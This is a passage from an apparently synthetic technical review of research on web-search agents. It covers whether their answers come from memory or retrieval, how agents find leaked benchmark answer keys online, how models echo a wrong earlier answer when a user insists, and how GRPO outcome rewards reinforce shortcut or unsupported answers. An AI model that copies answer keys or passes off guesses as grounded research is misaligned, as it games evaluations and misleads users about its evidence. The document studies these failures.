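A correlation between retrieving the gold document and answering correctly doesn't show that the search came before the answer. An agent that already suspects the answer can put it in a query, which will probably find the gold document, while an agent with no idea has to find the document from the clues alone. Memory would then raise both retrieval and accuracy.

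### Where do the queries come from?

In its third test, *LiveBrowseComp* uses the logs to trace where the key information in each query first appeared. It calls a query model-originated if that information appeared in the model's own reasoning before any search result. More than half of all queries were model-originated for every agent examined, and the share passed 60% late in the search.

A new idea in the model's reasoning can be a deduction rather than a memory. If one page gives a person's age and another gives the date of an interview, the agent can calculate a birth year and search for it. The agent didn't recall that year from memory, even though no page contains it.

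The result also depends on what researchers count as prior knowledge. Sang and colleagues found a much lower figure using hand-annotated search graphs. Their annotators marked prior knowledge only where neither the question nor earlier results explained what the agent had written, so rewording the question didn't count, although some calculated values did. Across 100 trajectories with 4,109 queries, they drew 656 links from prior knowledge. A query can have at most one such link, so prior knowledge entered at most 16% of the queries. The agents and many of the questions were different from those in *LiveBrowseComp*, but different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 16% and "more than half".

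*LiveBrowseComp* also measured how much of the supporting evidence agents used after retrieving it. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, the four agents used between 24.7% and 32.2% of it. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that agents with gold evidence usually answer correctly. One possible explanation is that agents retrieve the same facts repeatedly and have no reason to mention them each time.

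The origin of a query is weak evidence of whether the agent found a particular answer or already had it. It shows whether the agent or a document suggested the next step, but a good researcher also proposes many steps that no document suggested.

### Which came first, the answer or the evidence?

A narrower test ignores the queries and looks for the answer itself. Deng and colleagues define three measures for a successful trajectory τ:

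- The solving cost, Ω(τ), is the number of searches and other retrieval calls in the trajectory.
- The answer hit time is T_hit = min(T_tool, T_model). T_tool is the first round in which the correct answer appears in retrieved text, and T_model is the first in which it appears in the model's visible text. Anything before the first retrieval counts as round 0.
- The answer-before-evidence indicator, I_prior, is 1 if the model names the correct answer before retrieved text contains it, and 0 otherwise.

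One of their examples describes a coastal town, a Roman conqueror who crossed a boundary river, and a naval battle that led to the death of a legendary queen, and asks for the queen's name. The model proposed Cleopatra before it searched, then sent a query containing her name and retrieved a page about her. Here T_hit is 0 and I_prior is 1. A reader who saw only the final answer and the retrieved page would consider the answer well supported.

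In the bonobo example from earlier, I_prior is 1 for the agent that answered "pygmy chimpanzee" from memory and for the one that guessed. It is 0 for the complete search, but also for the single-hop shortcut, because that agent read the name in a search result before writing it. The indicator therefore detects answers that come from the model, but not faulty searches in which the answer comes from a page that doesn't connect it to the question.

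The hit time and solving cost can help with those, but only if one knows roughly how many searches the question needs. The OpenSeeker figures from earlier (50.2 searches, with the answer appearing after 2.5 rounds and named before the evidence in 20% of successful runs) come from one agent built on a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When Deng and colleagues gave the same 200 questions to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, it averaged 84.7 calls and 9.3 rounds, and named the answer before the evidence in 31.9% of successful runs.

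The choice of questions matters at least as much. The share of answers that Qwen3.5 named before finding the evidence ranged from 2.1% on the InfoSeek dataset to 31.9% on OpenSeeker. It was still 10.7% on the questions that Deng's team wrote to resist shortcuts.

People agreed with the indicator most of the time. Three annotators read 200 shuffled trajectories without knowing their indicator values. They confirmed that the model had proposed the answer before finding support in 89% of the trajectories with I_prior = 1, and in 3% of those with I_prior = 0. If those rates hold for OpenSeeker, the corrected share for the DeepSeek agent is

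0.20 × 0.89 + 0.80 × 0.03 ≈ 20.2%,

almost the same as the raw figure, because the two kinds of error cancel out.

The indicator has flaws that the annotators could not fix. It covers only what the model writes, so an agent that has a guess but doesn't write it down scores 0. An agent that lists five candidates and happens to include the right one scores 1, although it didn't know the answer. The measures also cover only successful runs, so they leave out every case in which the agent started with a wrong guess and stuck to it.

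### Does anything support the answer?

An agent that names its answer early may still verify it later. Sang and colleagues' search graphs are better suited to this question because they link each part of the final answer to the queries whose results support it.

Their support score combines three measures. The first is the shape of the evidence, which should form a chain if each step needs the one before, or separate strands if the clues are independent. The second is how many of the question's requirements appear in queries that contribute to the answer. The third is how much the agent relies on prior knowledge. The score ranked a randomly chosen correct trajectory above a randomly chosen incorrect one from the same agent 84% to 86% of the time, where chance is 50%.

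Prior knowledge by itself was a poor predictor of correctness. Ranking trajectories by how little they relied on it worked 71% of the time on BrowseComp and 63% on WebWalker-Hard, a set of questions about navigating websites. On the DeepSearchQA benchmark, it worked 49% of the time for questions with chained clues and 31% for questions with independent clues. A figure below 50% means that correct trajectories tended to rely more on prior knowledge. For independent clues, reliance is measured by whether the queries behind the answer contained unsupported ideas, so searching from a hunch was associated with correct answers on those questions. This result comes from only 25 questions and five agents, so the 31% could easily change with a larger sample.

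Counting prior knowledge anywhere in the trajectory, instead of only where it contributed to the answer, lowered the combined score's success rate from 84% to 78% on WebWalker-Hard and from 86% to 77% on the DeepSearchQA questions with independent clues. Guesses that the agent tried and dropped apparently did little harm.

Besides the 32 correct answers with poor support, the team's audit of 100 disagreements contained 68 wrong answers with good support scores. In one, the agent connected the clues to the singer Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic without evidence. It then kept collecting material about them, even though some of what it retrieved contradicted the question. The graph showed good support because the agent had searched for the question's requirements along the path to its answer, even though what it found did not satisfy them.

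The graph may also be wrong. A language model draws most of the links, and its agreement with the human annotators was lower for prior-knowledge links (F1 of 0.76) than for all links together (0.86). The method can pick out trajectories worth reading, but a developer who wants to know whether a particular answer came from memory would still have to read the log.

### Answers copied from a leaked test

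Some agents don't already know the answer but find it without working through the question. Exam questions and benchmark files are common on the web, often with their answers, so an agent that searches for the wording of a question may find the answer key.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such contamination on six medical benchmarks. They distinguished search results that point to a site hosting the benchmark, pages that contain the question's text without its answer, and pages that contain both. To detect these cases, they matched web addresses against known patterns, measured the longest stretch of text that a page shared with the question, and had a language model judge whether the page revealed the answer.

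Most of their experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba. On MedMCQA, which has questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it found the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions this way. Its accuracy rose from 19.25% at the turn when it found the leak to 79.45% one turn later. On MedQA, which has US licensing questions, such leaks were much rarer, but accuracy rose from 7.69% to 89.74%. The team scored a turn without a prediction as wrong, so the low starting figures partly reflect turns in which the agent hadn't yet given an answer.

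Finding the question without the answer or visiting a benchmark site didn't reliably help, so a count of visits to such sites would exaggerate the problem. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised overall scores by up to 4%. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much to its score.

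An agent that copies from an answer key passes most of the other tests. Like an agent that finds its answer through legitimate research, it fails when tested closed-book. It depends on retrieved text, the answer appears in that text before the agent writes it, and the search graph links the answer to a query. Only someone who reads the page will notice that it is a list of exam answers. Agents that train on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, as Search-R1 does, are unlikely to encounter such pages. For agents on the open web, blocking one site only partly solves the problem. Deng and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, a popular host for datasets, when they tested their agents, but the answers that Wang's team found were also on forums, study sites and question banks.

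### Confirmation or agreement?

There is a good case that starting from a remembered answer isn't a fault. Human researchers rarely begin without any idea of the answer. A historian who thinks she knows who wrote an anonymous letter will go straight to that person's papers, and nobody calls it cheating if the handwriting matches. Liu and colleagues found that agents succeed with different styles of search, including settling on a candidate and then verifying it. In their analysis, success depends on whether the queries reach the evidence.

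Suppose the agent in the bonobo example remembers that the Lomako reserve protects bonobos and searches for "Lomako reserve bonobo". The reserve's page confirms this, and a second search confirms that people once called bonobos pygmy chimpanzees. The agent's memory only improved its first query, and the retrieved text supports both hops, so the answer is grounded.

Now suppose the agent searches for "pygmy chimpanzee" and gets the bonobo page. Everything on the page is consistent with the agent's answer, but nothing on it shows which animal lives in the reserve, so it doesn't confirm the answer.

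A search confirms an answer only if the retrieved text establishes every link the question depends on and the agent would have changed its mind had the text said otherwise. The Bruno Mars agent met neither condition. A careful reader can check the first condition in the log, and Sang's graphs can help with part of that check. A log of a successful search can't establish the second, because it doesn't show what the agent would have done with different evidence. Testing that requires giving the agent a false belief and seeing whether evidence changes it.

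Pagadala and colleagues took a wrong answer that a model had given from memory, placed it in the conversation as the model's earlier reply, and then supplied passages that included the correct answer. For comparison, they gave the model the same passages without the earlier reply.

Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 points lower when the conversation contained its own confident wrong answer. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. In the cases gpt-oss no longer answered correctly, it declined to answer, which is a milder failure, more often than it repeated the error.

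The results were worse when the passages were on topic but contained neither the right answer nor the wrong one. When the earlier reply was tentative, 58.6% of the models' answers repeated it, and when it was confident, 81.8% did. These figures leave out the many cases in which a model declined to answer. Since the passages didn't mention the repeated answer, the models were merely agreeing with the earlier reply.

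In a smaller experiment, the team let two agents search for themselves and varied how the evidence reached them. Putting the gold page at the top of the first results often made no difference because the agents didn't open it. Placing a decisive passage directly in the context, rather than a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron used up its search budget without answering in 19 of 51 runs.

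Qwen3.5's large gain suggests that agents often change their answers once they read the right text, and that much of the difficulty is getting them to read it. The experiment covered only about 25 questions per agent, and a wrong answer written into the conversation may influence an agent more than a belief it hasn't stated. But this is the only test here that directly separates confirmation from agreement, because it varies the evidence while holding the agent's belief fixed. The closed-book score, the origin of the queries and the order of events all measure whether the agent already had a belief.

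An agent that remembers an answer during training and checks it properly practises checking, but not finding something it had no idea about. It will need that second skill when a user asks about last month's events.

### Questions about the last 90 days

*LiveBrowseComp* measures that skill with 335 questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from continuously updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. The benchmark leaves out widely reported events, which models can pick up quickly through later training, and facts that might still change. Three people tried each question with web search, and only questions that none of them solved within 30 minutes were kept.

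Each question needs only one recent clue. In one example, that clue is a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026. The question asks for the year of an older vulnerability of the same type, in an email marketing tool, with a severity score 0.7 points higher. The answer is 2020. A solver is meant to look up the recent vulnerability first and use it to identify the older one. But the question also mentions that attackers could use two PHP files with very similar names, which may be enough to find the tool directly. Reviewers checked whether older pages could replace the recent ones in the writer's chain of evidence, but not whether a solver could skip that part of the chain. A recent clue therefore guards against answering from memory better than against single-hop shortcuts.

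It works well against memory, as all the models scored below 2% without search. With search, the eleven models' average scores over four attempts ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop from BrowseComp is roughly 25 to 40 points according to the paper's summary, but 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average of about 29, when calculated from the paper's own scores.

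To check whether the new questions were harder than BrowseComp's, the team gave both sets to people who hadn't written any of the questions. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about the same time on each set. This is good evidence that the two sets are similarly difficult for people, who also can't have memorized much of BrowseComp.

If the models' scores dropped because they could no longer use their memory, the models with the highest closed-book scores should have dropped furthest. Across the six models in the blocking test, closed-book score and size of drop are weakly related. Drops are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

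| Model | Closed-book, BrowseComp-Plus (pass@4) | With search, BrowseComp | With search, LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |

MiniMax had by far the highest closed-book score, but GLM 5.1 lost more points. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the closed-book score may be the wrong measure of how memory helps a search. A model needs to know every link in the chain to answer from memory, but it may need only a good guess about one link to search well, such as which festivals took place in a certain town or which companies make a certain product. Models have this background knowledge for the events in BrowseComp, but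 much less of it for obscure events of the last three months.

The ranking of models changed as well. DeepSeek v3.2 came last of the eleven on BrowseComp, with 51.4%, but its 37.6% on the new questions put it ahead of GLM 5.1, which had scored 68.0% on BrowseComp. Agents solved a cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few turns, as one would expect if they already suspected the answer. This cluster largely disappeared on the new questions.

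The agents could recall almost none of the answers to the new questions, but they found 28% to 43% of them, so current agents can discover facts they didn't know. The benchmark will lose its value for measuring this as newer models learn the facts in it. The team has also published the questions on Hugging Face, where an agent with web access may one day find them.

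## How does an outcome reward give credit to a faulty search?

A training algorithm turns the outcome reward into small changes to the model's weights. For search agents, that algorithm is often group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train models on mathematics problems.

### From answers to advantages

GRPO compares each attempt at a question with the same model's other attempts at it:

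1. The model attempts the question G times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward R, here 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread.
4. It applies the result to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in that attempt.

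The number from step 3 is the advantage. For attempt i,

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R).

A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more likely when the model is in the same context again, and a negative advantage makes them less likely. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, but the arithmetic below leaves out that limit. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. Search is slower, and training for search agents usually uses fewer attempts per question.

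Step 4 skips only the search results in a trajectory. The model didn't write them, and Jin and colleagues exclude them from the update in Search-R1 because training a model to reproduce retrieved text could have unintended effects. A diagram in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the query, the analysis and the answer all get the same advantage.

### One group of eight

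Suppose a model attempts the bonobo question eight times, with these invented results.

| Attempts | What the agent did | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Found the reserve's page, then the bonobo page | pygmy chimpanzee | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Pasted in the question, got useless pages, answered from memory | pygmy chimpanzee | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Found both pages but misread which name to give | bonobo | 0 | −1 |
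| 2 | Pasted in the question, got useless pages, guessed wrongly | okapi | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 4/8 = 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The right answers get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Some teams divide by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, which gives ±0.94.

Two of these rows show errors in assigning credit. The agents that answered from memory get full credit for a useless query and for ignoring its results. The agents that found both pages get a penalty on every token, including those in two good queries, because of a mistake in the last line. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors. *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds that a wrong conclusion, or a step that throws away useful evidence,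 may also earn credit when it occurs in a successful trajectory.

Penalties on good queries may be common. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimate that 44% of the search steps that GRPO penalized in one model were probably correct. They count a step as probably correct if successful trajectories for the same question also retrieved all of its documents. Under that rule, the pasted-in question in the bonobo group would count as probably correct, because two successful trajectories retrieved the same useless pages.

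The sensible first query, "Lomako Yokokala reserve protected animal", opens four trajectories, two with an advantage of +1 and two with −1, so their advantages cancel out. The four advantages on the pasted-in question also cancel out. The update therefore has almost no effect on how likely the model is to choose a good query over a useless one, but it makes the answer "pygmy chimpanzee" more likely, whether or not the search results support it.

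Now suppose that one of the two agents that guessed "okapi" had remembered the right answer instead. Five of the eight attempts are then correct, and the advantages become +0.77 and −1.29. They add up as follows:

- pasted-in question: 3 × 0.77 − 1.29 ≈ +1.03
- sensible query: 2 × 0.77 − 2 × 1.29 ≈ −1.03

Training now makes the useless query more likely and the sensible one less likely, although the sensible query found the right page all four times. The same sum works for any behaviour. If n attempts in a group share it and a fraction s of them end in a right answer, their advantages add up to

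n × (s − mean(R)) / std(R).

GRPO reinforces a query if the attempts that contain it succeed more often than the group's average, whether or not the query found anything.

Short trajectories can also get stronger reinforcement per token. In *DeepSeekMath* and Search-R1, the algorithm divides each trajectory's contribution by the number of tokens the model wrote in it. If an answer from memory takes 60 tokens and a complete search takes 120, and both have an advantage of +1, each token of the memory answer gets twice as much reinforcement. Zhao and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the whole group, which removes this difference.

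### Groups that change nothing

If all eight attempts are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group produces no gradient and the weights don't change. A question that the model always answers from memory therefore wastes computing time but doesn't teach it to search badly.

The same is true when all eight attempts are wrong, even if some of them found much better evidence than others. In one of Wang and colleagues' training runs, this happened in 3,285 groups, about 40% of the total.

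The harm comes from questions with mixed results. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly how much each group contributes. If k of G attempts are right, the update is

σ × (average over right attempts − average over wrong attempts), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

The averages are of the weight changes that would make each attempt more likely. With eight attempts, k of them right, the multiplier σ is 0 when k is 0 or 8, 0.5 when k is 4, and 0.33 when k is 1 or 7, so a single right answer gives two-thirds of the multiplier of an even split.

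Bay and Yearick also give the chance that a group is uniform as q^G + (1 − q)^G, where q is the probability that the model answers the question correctly and G is the group size. For a group of eight, the chance is 92% when q = 0.99, 43% when q = 0.9 and under 1% when q = 0.5. So a fact that the model half remembers is more dangerous than one it knows perfectly, because a half-remembered fact nearly always produces a mixed group.

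Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of group among questions whose gold documents were missing from the search engine's corpus. The model answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, and 831 of them correctly on every attempt. The other 866 produced mixed groups, which the model could learn from, but it would probably learn the wrong thing.

A lucky guess on a hard question gets an especially large advantage. Suppose seven agents search carefully but the search engine never returns the bonobo page, and the eighth guesses correctly. The guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the careful searches get −0.38 each. Dividing by the standard deviation causes this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division enlarges advantages when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

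Among GRPO's variants, Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Bay and Yearick show that these choices change the size of a question's update but not its direction, so neither variant corrects the errors in the bonobo group.

A graded reward such as F1 can favor faulty searches even when all eight answers in a group are right. Suppose seven agents answer "pygmy chimpanzee" from memory, while the eighth does the complete search and answers "pygmy chimpanzee, Pan paniscus". The two extra words lower its F1 to 0.67. GRPO then rescales this small difference, giving the only complete search an advantage of −2.65 and each answer from memory +0.38.

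An exact-match reward avoids that, but only because it scores all right answers alike.

### Does the shortcut pay?

There is a respectable argument that none of this matters much in the long run. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though it checks only the answers, given one assumption. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and c the share of attempts that reason soundly. In a large group, the average advantages are

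- sound: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ
- unsound: −c(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, sound reasoning gets positive advantages on average and becomes more common. Occasional lucky answers don't matter because they are outnumbered.

The assumption is plausible for mathematics, where a bad derivation seldom produces the right number, but it may fail for search. In the original bonobo group, sensible and useless first queries each led to a right answer two times out of four, so α equals β and both averages are zero. If β is greater than α, the averages switch signs and GRPO makes unsound searches more common.

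Trivedi and colleagues give a simple model of when that could happen. They were designing a dataset, not training a search agent, but the incentive they describe is the same. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others. A complete search of k hops then succeeds with probability at most p^k. Suppose the model can also skip to the last hop and get it right with probability r. The shortcut's success rate doesn't fall as the question gets longer, so the complete search is the better bet only if

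r < p^k.

With p = 0.8, k = 3 and r = 0.6, the complete search succeeds 51.2% of the time and the shortcut 60%. With two hops, the complete search would succeed more often than the shortcut, at 64%, but with four its success rate would drop to 41%. Adding hops to a question therefore improves the shortcut's odds relative to the complete search, unless the added hops also make the end of the question harder to guess.

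If half the attempts use each route, Wen and colleagues' formulas with these numbers give complete searches an average advantage of about −0.09 and shortcuts about +0.09. The difference is small compared with the ±1 of single trajectories and could easily be reversed in any one group of eight, but it would add up over thousands of groups.

Whether the complete search or the shortcut earns more reward depends heavily on the agent's skill. For three hops and r = 0.6, the complete search earns more once p exceeds 0.84. An agent that starts just below that level could learn to take shortcuts before it becomes skilled enough for the complete search to earn more. A better search engine alone might prevent this.

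However, distraction and limits on the number of searches can make searching less successful than answering without it. A better agent, with p = 0.9, succeeds in 73% of three-hop searches, while one that answers without searching is right 60% of the time. If each search also has a 10% chance of derailing the searching agent, its success per hop falls to 0.81 and its overall success to 53%. The agents that answered "bonobo" were derailed in this way, since they would have been less likely to give the current name if they had never opened the page. Wang and colleagues allow three searches per question, so one failed query may prevent an agent from finding a three-hop answer.

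A designer can also deliberately penalize searching. *PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies a growing penalty from the third search onwards, alongside rewards for useful steps. With an outcome reward alone, a penalty of 0.043 per search would cancel the better agent's advantage over answering from memory.

### When searching pays anyway

These extensions are arithmetic, not experimental results. The model behind them also leaves out an important strategy, in which the agent searches first and guesses only if the search fails.

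With p = 0.8, k = 3 and r = 0.6, an agent that always notices a failed search, and guesses just as well afterwards, succeeds with probability

0.512 + 0.488 × 0.6 ≈ 0.80.

That beats both pure strategies. Searching is better than going straight to the shortcut as long as the agent notices more than about 30% of its failed searches. So the reward gives an agent good reason to keep searching, unless searches are penalized or misleading. But 36% of the right answers in this example are guesses after a failed search, and GRPO reinforces them as strongly as the rest.

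The shortcut also loses if it rarely works. At r = 0.1, even a mediocre searcher does better by completing all three hops.

Varied questions also help, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a shortcut works 60% of the time on some questions and 5% on the others, while a complete search works 51.2% of the time on both kinds. Always taking the shortcut earns more reward on average only if more than 84% of the questions are easy to guess. Variety won't prevent shortcuts, though, if the model can tell the two kinds apart, because it will then search fully only on the questions that are hard to guess.

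The assumption that all hops are equally hard may also make searching look worse than it is. If p is 1 for half the questions and 0.6 for the other half, the average is still 0.8, but complete three-hop searches succeed 60.8% of the time, slightly more often than the shortcut. GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so it would favour searching on the easy half and the shortcut on the hard half, where practice at searching is most needed.

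When Zhao and colleagues compared an outcome reward with three methods that give credit to individual steps, the outcome reward produced the highest average accuracy in three of five settings. This suggests that much of the misplaced credit averages out, although accuracy doesn't measure how many of the right answers came from faulty searches.

An outcome reward can even make agents search more. Wang and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of Natural Questions and HotpotQA with an outcome reward alone. The smaller model went from 2.28 searches per question to the maximum of three, and the larger one from 1.64 to three. Accuracy rose in both, so retrieval evidently helped. But the share of the smaller model's trajectories with a duplicate query also rose, from 24% to 42%. The reward doesn't penalize repeated queries, and if the answer is right, a repeated query gets as much credit as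 the query that found the evidence.

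## What has been observed in actual training runs?

Many training runs search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that lacks many of the pages the training questions depend on. Zhao and colleagues found that 295,331 of the gold documents for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue were missing from it. In their own training set of 9,000 questions, 3,321 had gold evidence that no query could retrieve.

As mentioned earlier, Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, and 831 every time. The other 866 gave the mixed results that a model learns from, and they make up nearly a tenth of the training set. Zhao and colleagues suspect that much of this training signal came from guesses based on parametric memory. Their prompt told the model to rely strictly on retrieved information and not make anything up, but the reward was the same whether or not it complied.

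### Did these answers really lack support?

An agent may have had evidence for its answer even if a gold document is missing from its search results. Wikipedia often gives the same fact on several pages, and the annotators marked only the pages that belonged to the question. If the bonobo page were missing, an agent might still learn the animal's old name from a page on great apes, and its answer would deserve the reward.

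Some of the right answers may also have been lucky guesses. An agent that guesses at random on a yes/no question will almost always get a mixture of right and wrong answers in eight attempts. Just over half of 2WikiMultihopQA's questions involve a comparison, so guessing could account for a fair number of the 866. It accounts for few of the 831, unless the model makes the same guess every time.

When the team put the missing pages back, one trained agent's exact-match score on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 45.95 to 70.55, so the agent had found no adequate substitute for them on about a quarter of the test questions.

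*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) gives a more direct count, based on the retrieved text instead of the annotations. In its training logs, 2–3% of all trajectories ended in a right answer that appeared in none of their search results. Groups made up entirely of these unsupported right answers were 0.5% of all groups. To separate poor queries from gaps in the corpus, the method also searches with queries built from the correct answer. Groups of unsupported right answers where these queries also failed to find the answer were under 0.1% of all groups. In at least four out of five of the unsupported groups, the corpus contained the answer but the agent hadn't retrieved it.

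The audit gives a comparable range for Search-R1. Each of the 831 questions contributed eight right answers, and each of the 866 contributed between one and seven. The total is 7,514 to 12,710 right answers to questions with missing documents, or 10% to 18% of the run's 72,000 trajectories. The two training runs may have differed in many ways, but the gap between 2–3% and 10–18% suggests that the correct answer often appeared somewhere in what Search-R1 retrieved.

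Even so, the fact that a page contains the answer is weak evidence that the page supports it. If the question is whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, any page that mentions Conan Doyle contains the right answer, even if it gives no birth date. The single-hop shortcut to "pygmy chimpanzee" would also pass the test. The 2–3% figure therefore probably leaves out many faulty searches, and the 10–18% figure includes some sound ones.

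### What the missing pages cost

Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents to make a corrected corpus. They trained agents on the incomplete and corrected corpora, using Search-R1 and three methods that also give credit to individual search steps, and tested all the agents on the corrected corpus. Training on the incomplete corpus lowered exact match by 2 to 6 points. When they retrained all the agents without the 3,321 questions, the difference in scores between the two training corpora shrank to about 1 point or less.

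The table gives the average exact-match score over five test sets, in percent. The second column counts the questions that produced mixed results even though their gold documents were missing.

| Training method | Mixed results | Incomplete corpus, all questions | Either corpus, without the 3,321 | Corrected corpus, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 866 | 43.7 | 45.8–46.1 | 49.5 |
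| GiGPO | 890 | 44.1 | 45.8–46.0 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 698 | 43.7 | 46.8–47.9 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 859 | 42.6 | 44.0–44.9 | 44.6 |

The fourth column shows a range because it covers two runs, one on each corpus. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which run used which corpus for three of the methods, but the scores are so close that it hardly matters.

Dropping the 3,321 questions whose evidence was missing raised Search-R1's score by 2.1 to 2.4 points over the run on the incomplete corpus, even though it left 37% fewer questions to train on. Keeping those questions and restoring their documents raised the score by 5.8 points. So a little over 2 points of the loss came from training on questions without their evidence, and the other 3.4 to 3.7 came from missing the useful practice those questions would have given.

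The damage to Search-R1 almost certainly came from the 866 questions with mixed results, because the other 2,455 produced uniform groups, which don't change the weights. This supports the suspicion that the reward trained the wrong behavior, but it doesn't show exactly what went wrong, because mixed groups both reinforce lucky or remembered answers and penalize sensible searches that found nothing. Either could have hurt the agent.

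The estimate is also rough. In another of the team's experiments, doubling the batch size lowered Search-R1's score by 1.9 points, nearly as much as the damage being estimated. Still, dropping the questions raised the scores of all four methods, by 1.4 to 4.2 points. It also shortened training, which might have helped by itself, since the team often saw scores peak early and then decline. But on the corrected corpus, all four methods scored higher with the longer run, though Tree-GRPO did so by only 0.6 points.

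Agents that earn reward without evidence don't always search less. Search-R1 averaged 2.23 searches per question after training on the incomplete corpus and 1.72 after training on the corrected one. The other three methods produced agents that searched less after training on the incomplete corpus. IGPO, for example, averaged 1.67 searches, compared with 2.99 after training on the corrected corpus. The number of searches is evidently a poor guide to whether training has gone wrong.

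### Skipped, repeated and malformed searches

*Beyond Outcome Reward* examines failures that can be identified from the log without judging the evidence. The researchers trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with exact match as the only reward. They then tested the agents on seven datasets and called a trajectory deficient if the agent never searched, repeated a query, or made a malformed or meaningless search call.

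In the smaller model, 23.36% of trajectories were deficient. The agent answered correctly in 19.78% of these and in 52.04% of the others. The share of all trajectories that were both deficient and correct was therefore

0.2336 × 0.1978 ≈ 4.6%.

The figure is approximate because the two accuracies imply an overall accuracy of 44.5%, while the paper reports 36.0%. Depending on which overall accuracy is right, deficient trajectories produced between 10% and 13% of the correct answers. The larger model did better. Its published retrieval figures imply that about 11% of its trajectories were deficient, and 17.4% of those were correct, so about 1.9% of all its trajectories were both deficient and correct.

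In one respect, these percentages overstate the share of right answers without support, because 43.23% of the smaller model's deficient trajectories did retrieve text containing the correct answer. For example, an agent that sends a good query twice has wasted a search but may still have a grounded answer.

In another respect the figures are too low, because the definition misses well-formed searches that find nothing relevant. The agent that pasted in the bonobo question, got pages about Saint Barthélemy and answered from memory would count as an effective searcher. Searches like this are common. Of the trajectories that failed to retrieve the correct answer, only 33.3% were deficient for the smaller model and 19.58% for the larger one. For the smaller model, about 27% of all trajectories were therefore not deficient but never retrieved the answer. The number of these that still ended in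 a correct answer would be a better measure of the problem than the 4.6%.

The large gap in accuracy doesn't prove that deficient searching caused the wrong answers, because a hard question makes an agent more likely both to repeat itself and to fail. The figures also describe agents after training, so they can't show that the outcome reward created these habits. They do show that many of the habits remained after training with that reward. By contrast, the team's own training method, which first rewards retrieval by itself, cut the deficient share of the smaller model's trajectories to 6.96%.

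### Easy questions and hard ones

A simple subtraction can give a lower bound on unsupported answers when an agent is right more often than it retrieves the answer. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) applies it to an agent called PoG, which looks up facts in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) under the guidance of prompts. PoG answered 39.33% of questions correctly but reached the right answer in the graph on only 35.70%, so at least

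(39.33 − 35.70) / 39.33 ≈ 9.2%

of its correct answers appeared in nothing it had retrieved. The true share is higher if PoG sometimes reached the answer and still got the question wrong. An agent can evidently do this without reinforcement learning. KG-R1, an agent that did have such training, failed to retrieve 45.95% of the supporting facts, though some of those failures must have ended in wrong answers.

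Correct answers without supporting evidence are very rare on harder questions. Liu, Mao and colleagues compared six recent agents on BrowseComp-Plus and found 366 questions on which some agents retrieved gold evidence and others didn't. On these questions, agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time when they retrieved the evidence and 2.2% of the time when they didn't. These are test results, not training logs, but they suggest that the problem depends heavily on the questions. Questions in HotpotQA and similar training sets are about well-known facts far more often than those in BrowseComp-Plus.

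### Does the problem grow during training?

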